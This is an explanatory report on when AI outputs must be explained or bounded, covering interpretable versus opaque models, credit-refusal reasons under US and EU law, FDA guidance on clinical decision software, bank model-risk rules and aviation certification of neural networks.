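# When AI output must be explained or bounded for safety, and what opaque models cannot provide

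## What does it mean to explain or to bound an AI output, and what makes a model opaque?

An artificial intelligence system uses a model to turn an input, such as a medical record or a camera image, into an output, such as a risk score, a recommendation or a steering command. In most current systems, developers build the model by machine learning, fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. When a wrong output can injure people or lead a lender to refuse them a loan, a good average record is often not enough for those who must rely on the system or live with its results. Some of them want an explanation, a statement of how the system reached a particular output, in a form they can use. Others want a bound, a limit that holds under stated conditions, either on the system's outputs or on how often they are wrong.

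Suppose a system recommends insulin doses to people with diabetes, and it recommends six units before lunch. An explanation would account for why the system recommended six units, while a bound would establish a limit that its recommendations can never exceed, such as ten units.

Now suppose the system is a simple formula: one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate in the meal, plus one unit for every 2 millimoles per litre by which blood sugar exceeds 6. A patient who is about to eat 40 grams and has a reading of 10 gets four units for the food and two for the blood sugar. This arithmetic explains the recommendation completely, and anyone can check it by hand. But the formula puts no bound on the dose, so if the patient types 400 grams by mistake, it recommends 42 units.

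Suppose we replace the formula with a large neural network whose workings nobody can follow, and add an instruction that reduces any result above ten to ten. The output now can't exceed ten, whatever the patient types, but we can no longer explain why it is six for this lunch and not four.

An explanation and a bound are separate properties, but a model that people can follow makes some bounds easier to find. A reader can work out from the formula that the dose stays at or below ten if the meal has at most 60 grams of carbohydrate and the reading is at most 14. Somebody still has to do that calculation and make sure the inputs stay within those limits.

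### Three kinds of bound

The cap at ten units is a hard limit on the output. It is convenient because engineers can impose it without knowing anything about the model. But it is crude, because it still allows a ten-unit dose when someone's blood sugar is already low, and that dose can seriously harm them.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model's own outputs satisfy a stated property for every input in a stated set. For the insulin system, the property might be that the dose is at most one unit whenever the blood sugar reading is between 2 and 4 and the meal is at most 20 grams. Testers could try thousands of combinations in that range and still miss one that produces a larger dose, whereas a proof covers them all. The proof does not cover a reading of 4.1, and it cannot show that one unit was the medically right limit.

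A statistical limit restricts how often the model is wrong. Someone must first define an error, say a dose more than two units away from the one a specialist would choose. Suppose testers then try the system on 300 patients picked at random and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. The testers can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. This holds only while the patients it is used on resemble the patients in the test. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was developed on and the data it receives in use, can invalidate the figure without anyone noticing. A limit on the rate of errors also does not restrict their size, so the rare wrong dose could be three units off or forty.

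### Where opacity comes from

A model is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, which can happen because its workings are secret or because they are too complex. The ISO/IEC (2025) specification on explainability has separate terms for the two cases. A "closed box" shows outsiders only its outputs, while an "opaque box" has no structure that a person could make sense of. People commonly call both black boxes.

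COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts have used in bail and parole decisions, shows that secrecy alone can make a model opaque. Experts designed it from surveys, without any standard machine-learning algorithm. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin concludes from its documentation that it would count as an interpretable model if its owner released it. Few people could work out a score from its more than 130 factors in their heads, but publishing the model would remove most of its opacity, because they could follow the calculation on paper.

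It would not do the same for a large neural network, because of how developers make one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic design. Data pass through layers of connected nodes. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and during training an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes.

For the insulin system, training might go like this. The developers collect many thousands of patient records, each with the dose that a specialist chose, and start the network with random weights. They feed in the first record. Each node multiplies the numbers that reach it by the weights on its connections, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function and passes the answer on. The last node outputs nine units where the specialist gave six. The algorithm then calculates, for every weight in the network, how the error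 would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves each one a little in the direction that makes the error smaller:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

The process then repeats with the next record, perhaps millions of times, until the errors stop shrinking. No one chooses the value of a particular weight or decides what it should stand for.

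In a program written by hand, the requirement "never recommend more than ten units" corresponds to a line of code. A reviewer can find that line, test it, and see what goes wrong without it. Engineers of aircraft software trace requirements to code in much this way. A neural network has code too, but that code only multiplies, adds and passes numbers along, and nearly the same code could sort photographs. The weights make the network an insulin model. Each output depends on a great many weights, each of which can affect many other outputs. If the network has stayed within the ten-unit limit so far, that is a by-product of the examples it was fitted to. A reviewer cannot look up the limit anywhere in the network, and it may recommend fourteen units for an unusual patient.

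When a company publishes the weights of a large network, the network is no longer secret but is just as complex. ISO/IEC state in a note to their definition of intrinsic interpretability that access is not sufficient, and that a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), who drafted a transparency standard for autonomous systems, list among their open questions in *IEEE P7001* whether a system is transparent if people can inspect every part of it and still not understand the behaviour that emerges.

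Publishing a model's weights does help researchers. With a closed language model, they have only the text it returns and, for some products, the probabilities of its outputs. Open weights add the full range of output probabilities and all the internal states. According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), this is enough for many, but not all, questions about how a model works. Questions about how the training data shaped its behaviour often also require the data or snapshots from the course of training. A specialist might one day use this material to construct an explanation, but it does not directly give an answer to a patient who asks about six units.

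Neural networks need not be opaque, however. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes transformers that code can rebuild from a 200-word description, without computing any weights from task data. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models. On algorithmic tasks, all 13 rebuilt models reached 100% accuracy on held-out test items. On language-processing tasks, the rebuilt models lost about 1.4 points on average. If 200 words are enough to rebuild a model, a person can plausibly understand how it works. But these networks are for particular tasks, and the result does not show that anyone could write such a description of a large general-purpose model after its training.

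### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

An interpretable model, such as the insulin formula, is simple or structured enough that a person can follow its actual computation. Rudin, who argues for using such models in high-stakes decisions, gives the example of a rule list that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. She doubts that a single definition of interpretability can serve every field. A short list of rules suits tabular data, while in other fields a useful model might base its predictions on similar past cases or be constrained to follow a known physical law.

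A post-hoc explanation is an account that a separate method produces after an opaque model has given its output. The method may fit a small, readable model to the opaque one's behaviour, or it may generate a sentence of reasons. Either way, the explanation is separate from the opaque model and can be inconsistent with it.

Explanations also differ in how much they cover. ISO/IEC calls an explanation local if it describes how a model determined one prediction, and global if it describes how the model determines its predictions in general. "Four units for the food and two for the blood sugar" is a local explanation, and the formula is a global one. Anyone who has the formula can derive the local explanation for every patient, but a local explanation is not enough to derive the global one. Someone who learns that the meal mattered most in one recommendation learns very little about the next,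 and even many local explanations of an opaque network may never show how it works as a whole.

An explanation is faithful when it correctly describes what caused the model's output, and plausible when people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates these two properties and imagines a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, since the judge has no reason to suspect it. In the insulin example, the screen might show "large meal, raised blood sugar" beside the six units. This explanation would be plausible, because it is a good reason to give six units, but it would be unfaithful if the network had responded to a code for the clinic that supplied the record.

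Faithfulness is harder to check than to define. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. An observer who reads that the model based a dose on the size of the meal will expect a smaller meal to lead to a smaller dose, and can check by changing the meal in the input.

A dispute over COMPAS shows why the choice of related inputs matters. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce many of the predictions of a model that does not. An observer who tested such an explanation on ordinary defendants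 might well find that it predicted the scores. To expose the mismatch, the observer would have to change a defendant's race, hold everything else fixed and see whether the score moved. This test requires running the model, which outsiders cannot do when it is kept secret.

Other tests of faithfulness rest on other assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes all such tests for language models as proxies whose conclusions can vary between tasks and models, and it treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

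### Who needs an account, and for what

How much faithfulness matters, and how much detail, depends on what the reader of an account is going to do with it.

Developers want to find faults and can change the system, so an account of its inner workings is useful to them even if nobody else could read it. The account has to be faithful, or they will repair the wrong thing. For example, the developers of the insulin network need to learn about the clinic code.

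An operator has to decide right away whether to act on a particular output. ISO/IEC give the example of a doctor who considers overruling a diagnostic tool because its suggestion is atypical. It would help the doctor to know which findings led to the suggestion and compare them with the patient, who may have a condition that the record leaves out. A general explanation of how the network works would be of no use for this decision.

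A person affected by a decision may want to contest it or to get a different one next time. ISO/IEC allow an explanation for such people to favour aspects of the input that they can understand and control, even if this makes it less faithful. This is sensible for a loan applicant who wants to know what to change before applying again. It is much less useful to an applicant who believes the refusal was wrong, because an objection to a factor that played no part in the decision will fail.

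After an accident, investigators can use only what the system stored beforehand. Winfield and colleagues define five levels of transparency for them. For robots, the first level is a recording of the situation around the robot. The second is a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's outputs. The third is a log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions, the fourth adds the reasons for those decisions, and the fifth adds tools for visualising the log. Any manufacturer can log inputs and outputs for any kind of model, but logging the reasons for decisions requires access to the control system's internal processes. If that system is an opaque network, access alone yields millions of numbers and no reasons that an investigator could read.

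## Which decisions about people must come with reasons?

When an automated decision about a person is based on wrong information, that person is often the only one who could notice. Suppose a credit file lists an unpaid debt that belongs to someone else with the same name. If the lender tells the applicant it refused her a loan because of the debt, she can see the mistake and have it corrected. If she learns only that she did not qualify, the entry stays in the file and the next lender may refuse her too. Reasons also let a doctor reject bad advice, such as a dose calculated for healthy kidneys when the patient's are failing.

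A person who is given a score without reasons may be unable to get a mistake in it corrected, as happened to Glenn Rodriguez. In 2016 a New York parole board refused to release him, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, after COMPAS gave him a high risk score. Rodriguez discovered that one of the inputs to the score was wrong. But the company behind COMPAS kept the weights of the inputs secret, so he could not show how much the mistake had changed his score, and he could not persuade anyone to correct it, the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler explained in the *New York Times* in 2017. He had to argue for his release in spite of the score, and he left prison only in May 2017.

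Rodriguez could have learned whether the mistake mattered without understanding all of COMPAS, if someone with access to the model had run it again with the right answer and compared the scores.

Reasons are less useful when the rules leave little to argue about. ProPublica reported that a new Louisiana law hands much of the parole board's power to a risk score called TIGER, which prevents thousands of prisoners from getting early release. The score focuses on factors that prisoners cannot change and does not count their efforts at rehabilitation. A prisoner who knew exactly how TIGER calculated his score could check that the entries about him were right, but could do nothing else to improve it.

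### Credit refusals in the United States

US lenders had to give reasons long before they used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to send the applicant an adverse-action notice that either states the specific, principal reasons or explains that the applicant can ask for them. Requiring reasons makes it harder for lenders to hide illegal ones and helps applicants learn what to correct or improve.

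Regulation B expressly rejects the notice "You did not reach the minimum score in our credit-scoring system" as too vague. A notice would be acceptable if it truthfully said that the applicant's credit card balances were high compared with their limits and that the applicant had been in their current job for a short time. The lender does not have to explain how much each factor counted, or why. But under the official commentary on the regulation, it must name the factors it really used, even if an applicant would find them odd. The commentary gives the age of the applicant's car as an example.

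Even with a simple model, a lender has some choice over which reasons to call the principal ones. Suppose it adds up points for four factors and requires at least 200. The commentary accepts two ways of choosing the reasons for a refusal. The lender may look for the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. These invented figures show that the choice can matter:

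| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 70 | 75 | 98 |
| Card balances | 20 | 55 | 52 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 40 | 38 |
| Income | 40 | 32 | 45 |
| Total | 145 | 202 | 233 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, the applicant loses the most points on card balances (35) and time in the job (25). Compared with all applicants, she loses the most on card balances (32) and payment history (28). A lender that gives two reasons could therefore give her either pair. Both would be accurate, but they would lead her to work on different things before she applies again.

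A neural network has no such table of points, so the lender has to estimate how much each factor contributed, usually with a post-hoc method such as SHAP or LIME. The notice is only as accurate as that estimate.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, addressed this problem in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) dealt with lenders that use complex algorithms. In the accompanying press release, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that these lenders must still explain their specific reasons. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *CFPB Circular 2022-03* that this duty applied even where the model prevents the lender from identifying those reasons accurately. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) said that these lenders could not rely on the checklist of reasons in the CFPB's sample forms if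 those reasons were not the real ones.

On 12 May 2025, the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including the 2022 circular, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. It appears to have withdrawn the 2023 circular too, since the law firm WBK, in *Federal Regulatory Developments*, includes "multiple guidance items" on notices for AI-based credit denials among the withdrawals. According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the Bureau reasoned that it should reissue even lawful guidance only if doing so was necessary and would reduce compliance burdens.

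The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, which still requires specific reasons and has no exception for models that are hard to understand. A lender that defended itself by saying its model was too complex to explain would still have a weak case, but an applicant can no longer cite the regulator's statement that complexity is no excuse.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

The leading case in the European Union began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a phone contract for 10 euros a month to a woman known in the proceedings as CK. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions of this kind. CK asked for it, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide it. Dun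 & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more than it already had.

Dun & Bradstreet had explained little to CK. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score and other information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had infringed her rights, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK then sued to have the ruling enforced.

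The Vienna court that heard this new case appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell CK. The expert's list included the personal data that went into the score, the mathematical formula, CK's value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let CK check this information, the expert added a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the GDPR requires.

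On 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data to reach the result. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it.

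But the company cannot meet this duty by handing over its algorithm or describing every step in detail. The CJEU held this because the right exists to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, and they cannot do that without understanding the reasons for it. A formula with dozens of terms might satisfy an expert, but CK would not learn from it what had counted against her.

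The court suggested it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. For instance, the company might say she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. A company can produce such a statement for an opaque model by changing an input and running the model again, so this part of the judgment does not require an interpretable model. However, several changes might each have reversed the refusal, and the company could mention the least embarrassing one. If her sex had also counted against her, a statement about her address would not reveal it.

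The words "actually applied" effectively require a faithful explanation. A claim of equal weighting does not satisfy the judgment if the company calculated the score another way. The court added that if the real profile differed from the one CK received, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the difference.

CK may not be able to verify the explanation herself, though. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this. The judge deciding on CK's access must therefore be able to see the formula, even if she cannot. A similar procedure in New York could have shown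 how the wrong input affected Rodriguez's score.

The GDPR right covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In its 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a company can be making such a decision even if it only supplies a score to a client. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects*, the score itself counts as the decision if the client "draws strongly" on it. The right may not apply where a member of staff really weighs the score against other evidence.

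### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations base on output from a high-risk AI system, even if a human makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits, but only where other EU law does not already provide it.

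At an earlier stage, Article 13 requires the developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, its technical means of providing information that helps to explain an output. A bank that buys a scoring system needs this information before it can give its customers a useful explanation. But Article 13 does not specify how much transparency is enough, and it does not ban opaque models.

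The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", *National Law Review*, July 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter, on remedies, but it depends on the system being high-risk, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

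One criticism of duties like these is that an organisation can satisfy them with a technical explanation that does not help the person who receives it. Suppose a bank sends a refused applicant a chart on which "address stability" has a value of −0.31 and "account behaviour" a value of −0.18. The bank has disclosed something about its model, but the applicant still cannot tell whether an entry is wrong or what she should dispute.

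For the GDPR, the Dun & Bradstreet judgment requires an intelligible explanation and ties that requirement to the person's ability to contest the decision. On that reading, a chart the person cannot understand would fail. The judgment does not deal with explanations that are clear but empty. "The system assessed your financial situation, and our staff considered the result" is easy to understand but useless to someone who wants to object. Whether Article 86 of the AI Act rules out such explanations will depend on how courts interpret "the main elements of the decision", which they have had little occasion to do yet.

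### Software that advises doctors

In US medicine, the explanation is for the clinician, who has to decide whether to accept a recommendation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some advisory software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must give recommendations to health professionals and work from medical information such as diagnoses and test results, and it must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

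The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out what this review requires in its latest guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026). The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the legal test in other ways. It recommends that they state who the software is for and which patient data it needs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. A doctor should be able to judge whether the patients in the development data resemble her own. For the individual patient, the software should show the relevant information and point out anything missing or unexpected. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, and whether or not it is proprietary.

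In one of the FDA's examples, software that matches the records of patients with end-stage kidney disease to practice guidelines can pass the test because the doctor sees the guidelines, how the patient's data match their criteria, and whether any expected data were missing. In another, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails, although its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. They do not adequately disclose which information it takes from the patient's record, how the cases divide between sites or by breast density, or which key variables influenced the recommendation. The doctor cannot judge from the size of the data set alone whether the advice suits her patient.

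The guidance accepts machine learning as a basis for recommendations, so the developers of the mammogram program might be able to fix it without replacing the model. They could disclose the inputs and describe the data more fully. Identifying the key variables would be harder if the model is a large neural network, because the developers would have to use a post-hoc method and the doctor would have to trust the result.

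The FDA also considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the test, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the recommendation. It expects urgency to worsen automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should have corrected it. A program that detects sepsis from a patient's records and raises an alarm is therefore a device, however well its developers explain it. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington points out that the FDA has still not settled which decisions count as time-critical. The examples in the guidance give some indication, since a forecast of future cardiovascular risk can escape regulation but a forecast for the next 24 hours cannot.

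The simple insulin formula in the previous section would not qualify either, although anyone can follow it. The FDA lists software that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from carbohydrates and blood sugar as a device, because it is meant for the patient instead of a health professional and supports a time-critical decision.

A product that fails the test can still be sold, but the FDA can regulate it as a device, and the company may first have to obtain clearance or approval. In effect, US law lets developers choose between giving clinicians enough information to judge each recommendation and submitting the software to a regulator that judges it as a product. This seems sensible to me where the regulator's evidence is good, but clearance cannot reveal a mistake in a particular patient's record.

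### Models inside banks

Bank supervisors want explanations of models for another reason. A bank that misunderstands its own models can misjudge its risks and lose money. These explanations are for the specialist inside the bank who must validate a model before the bank relies on it.

On 17 April 2026 the three US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* asks validators to examine whether a model's design and assumptions make sense. For some models, it suggests that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind them. A bank can therefore validate an opaque model partly by comparing its results with those of other models. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will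 not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

According to both the Federal Reserve's text and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies call these models "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models, such as a conventional machine-learning model that scores loan applications. It does not cover a language model that reads an applicant's bank statements and drafts a recommendation.

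The Federal Reserve still expects banks to set the controls for such a system through their own risk management, and the OCC announced that the agencies would ask for information about banks' use of AI. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, complains that bankers must sort out many of the problems themselves in the meantime. Despite the exclusion, Regulation B still entitles an applicant to specific reasons if the language model's recommendation leads to a refusal.

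Canada has chosen a wider scope. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) will apply *Guideline E-23* to banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies from 1 May 2027. According to OSFI's *Backgrounder*, the guideline covers all types of models and prohibits no particular approach to modelling. A Canadian bank may therefore use an opaque model, but the guideline still applies to it. After institutions asked for more guidance on explainability during the consultation, OSFI added it throughout the stages of a model's life.

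### What makes a setting demand an account

The case for requiring reasons is strongest when someone has relevant information that the system lacks. Rodriguez knew that an input was wrong, and a doctor may know that a patient has stopped taking a drug that is still in the record. Reasons let such people connect what they know to the output. Reasons add much less when nobody could have better information than the system.

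The person given the reasons also needs the time and power to change the result. A refused borrower can spend weeks disputing an entry, and a doctor planning treatment for a chronic disease can read the guidelines behind a recommendation. There is no time for either in the few seconds before a collision. If a parole board has to follow a score, a prisoner can use the reasons to correct false entries, but not to persuade the board to give an entry less weight.

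The need for reasons also depends on whether mistakes would come to light without them. A lender that approves a bad loan sees its error when the borrower defaults, but it gets no such evidence when it refuses someone who would have repaid. If it refuses 1,000 people, of whom 300 would have repaid in full, those 300 mistakes do not appear in its error rate. A prisoner who is kept in prison likewise cannot show that he would not have reoffended. In these settings, a good track record is weaker evidence than it looks, and objections from the people affected are one of the few ways to find mistakes.

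The grounds for a decision can matter as well as its accuracy. A lender may not refuse someone because of race, even if race would improve its predictions. A limit on the error rate cannot show that a lender has obeyed this rule, because a model could predict repayment very well and still rely on race, directly or through other data.

A decision must matter enough to justify the effort of explaining it, but the stakes can be as modest as CK's phone contract. High stakes alone do not make an explanation necessary. An insulin pump that adjusts the dose every few minutes while its user sleeps could kill her, but she cannot read its reasons or overrule it, so she needs to know that it will never deliver a dangerous dose.

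## Which machines must have provable limits on what they do?

When an insulin pump adjusts a person's dose while she sleeps, she relies on its engineers to have worked out beforehand how it could harm her, and how often. Engineers had a method for this long before machine learning, and regulators of aircraft, cars, industrial plants and nuclear reactors require some version of it. Aviation's version is among the strictest, and aviation regulators have published detailed plans for dealing with neural networks.

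### From a hazard to a line of code

Engineers designing a system that lands an airliner automatically begin with a hazard analysis, in which they list the ways the system could fail and work out what each failure would cause. If the system switches itself off at 3,000 feet in clear weather, the pilots can land by hand, but if it pushes the nose down at 50 feet, the aircraft may hit the ground before they can react.

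The engineers then set a tolerable rate for each failure. Under the certification guidance for large aeroplanes, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and one that would significantly increase the crew's workload must happen less than about once in 100,000.

Figures like these work well for parts that wear out. Engineers know roughly how often a certain type of sensor breaks. If each of two independent sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. Software, which doesn't wear out, fails when an input exposes a mistake in its design, and then every copy fails on that input.

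Engineers can't look up a failure rate for new software, so they assign each component an assurance level, which sets how much evidence it needs based on the harm its failure could do. Levels for airborne software run from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where it would not affect safety. DO-178C, the main standard for such software, sets 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D.

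Many of these objectives connect requirements to code. The landing system might be required to limit how steeply it descends below 100 feet. Engineers break this down into smaller requirements, such as reading the height 20 times a second, comparing it with 100 feet and reducing any command that is too steep. Programmers write code for each one. Reviewers trace the code back to the requirements and question any line that has no requirement behind it. Testers then check every requirement and measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code their tests have run. This shows them if no test ever reached the instructions for heights below 100 feet.

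### Where a neural network breaks the chain

Suppose the landing system uses a neural network to find the runway in camera images. The hazard analysis hardly changes, because steering towards the wrong place has the same consequences whatever caused the mistake. The assurance level still follows from those consequences.

The difficulty starts with the requirements. Engineers can require the network to locate the runway to within five metres, but they can't break this down into rules about pixels. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at the aerospace companies Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the training images take the place of the missing rules. If the images include no snow-covered runways, the specification has a gap that nobody can find by reading the requirements.

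Reviewers also can't trace the rule "stay within five metres" to any part of the code or the weights, just as they couldn't trace the ten-unit limit in the insulin network.

Structural coverage is almost meaningless for a neural network, because every image passes through the whole network. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Testing with one sunny photograph would therefore give the same score as testing with a million images taken in all weathers.

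Good tests are also harder to choose for a network. For the hand-written limit, testers would try heights of 99, 100 and 101 feet, because they know the behaviour should change there. They don't know where a network's behaviour changes. A slight shift in the light might move its estimate of the runway's position by 40 metres, and testers can't try every possible image.

Developers train the network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a small one in the aircraft. The conversion may round the weights, which can change some outputs, so the engineers must show that the earlier test results still apply.

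The industry had recognised most of these problems by 2021, when the standards body SAE International published *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which compared existing standards with the way developers build machine-learning systems. These problems matter most at level A, where DO-178C relies on structural coverage and on tracing code to detailed requirements, and less at level D, where it requires neither.

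### Why testing cannot fill the gap

An obvious alternative is to fly the system for long enough to measure its failure rate directly. Suppose failures happen independently, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is

P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of λ that makes this chance 0.05, which is ln(20)/n, or almost exactly 3/n. Engineers who have seen no failures in 3,000 hours can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours. The same rule gave a limit of 1% for the 300 insulin patients.

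To show a rate below one per billion hours, they would need three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates three million hours a year, so the test would take 1,000 years. For the less serious failures it would be much shorter:

| Worst effect of a failure | Assurance level | Tolerable rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 aircraft |
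|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | 1,000 years |
| Hazardous | B | 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million | 10 years |
| Major | C | 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| Minor | D | 1 per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | Less than a day |

These times assume that the test has no failures. With one failure, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the 1,000 years become nearly 1,600. The times also assume that the engineers notice every failure, that the test flights resemble later ones, and that nobody changes the system. If the developers retrain the network after 20 years, they can't simply count the hours flown with the old one.

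Simulation is much faster. If 10,000 computers each simulated flights at 100 times normal speed, they would complete three billion hours in about four months. But this would limit only the failure rate in the simulator. If its programmers forgot that wet tarmac reflects the runway lights, none of the three billion hours would test that danger.

Engineers also cannot easily reach the figure by installing two networks, as they do with sensors. Suppose each network fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, the networks would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if both learned from similar images, the same fog may confuse both. If one in 100 of the first network's failures also affects the second, they will fail together once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure.

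The same arithmetic applies to hand-written software. Nobody tests a flight-control program for three billion hours before certifying it. Regulators accept the program because tests are only part of the evidence, and much of the rest comes from tracing the code back to its requirements. A neural network needs the same extra evidence but can't be traced this way. Mathematical proofs could supply some of that evidence, for properties that engineers can state precisely.

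### What European regulators allow in the air

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in describing what could replace the missing evidence. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, EASA proposed a process called learning assurance. Developers must show that their data are correct and representative, that they have found and corrected training errors, and that the network works well enough on unseen data. They must also quantify how much its performance could drop on new data. The paper is guidance, not law, but EASA can refer to it when a company applies for approval.

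Much of this evidence depends on the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For the landing camera, it might cover daylight approaches to paved runways from certain distances and angles. Developers then have to show that their data cover the whole range. Even when engineers can't trace an output to a requirement, they can still check whether the input fell inside that range.

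EASA also calls explainability "a key property that any safety-related AI-based system should possess", and it asks for different explanations for different people. Operational explainability gives pilots or air traffic controllers the information they need in time to act on it, such as a warning that the camera has lost sight of one edge of the runway. Development explainability gives engineers, certifiers and accident investigators a more detailed technical account.

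Even when developers do all this well, EASA initially refuses machine-learning components at the two highest assurance levels for individual components, item development assurance levels (IDAL) A and B. For unsupervised learning, in which the training examples have no correct answers attached, it accepts only level D. Its reasons are that the industry has little experience operating such systems and that some of the hardest objectives still have no accepted method of meeting them. EASA does not cite the testing arithmetic, but that arithmetic supports a similar limit, because a fleet can gather useful evidence for a level C component in weeks but would need centuries for level A.

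Aviation standards sometimes let engineers assign a component a lower assurance level when other, independent components protect against the same hazard. EASA does not allow this reduction for items inside a machine-learning component, so developers can't avoid the restriction by arguing that the network is only a small part of a larger system.

The restriction also applies whether or not a human makes the final decision. EASA grades AI separately by how much authority it has. At Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it can act under a person's full oversight, and at Level 3 it has full authority and a person at most monitors it remotely. A Level 1 system that only displays advice can still be safety-critical, for example if pilots flying in cloud have nothing else to guide them.

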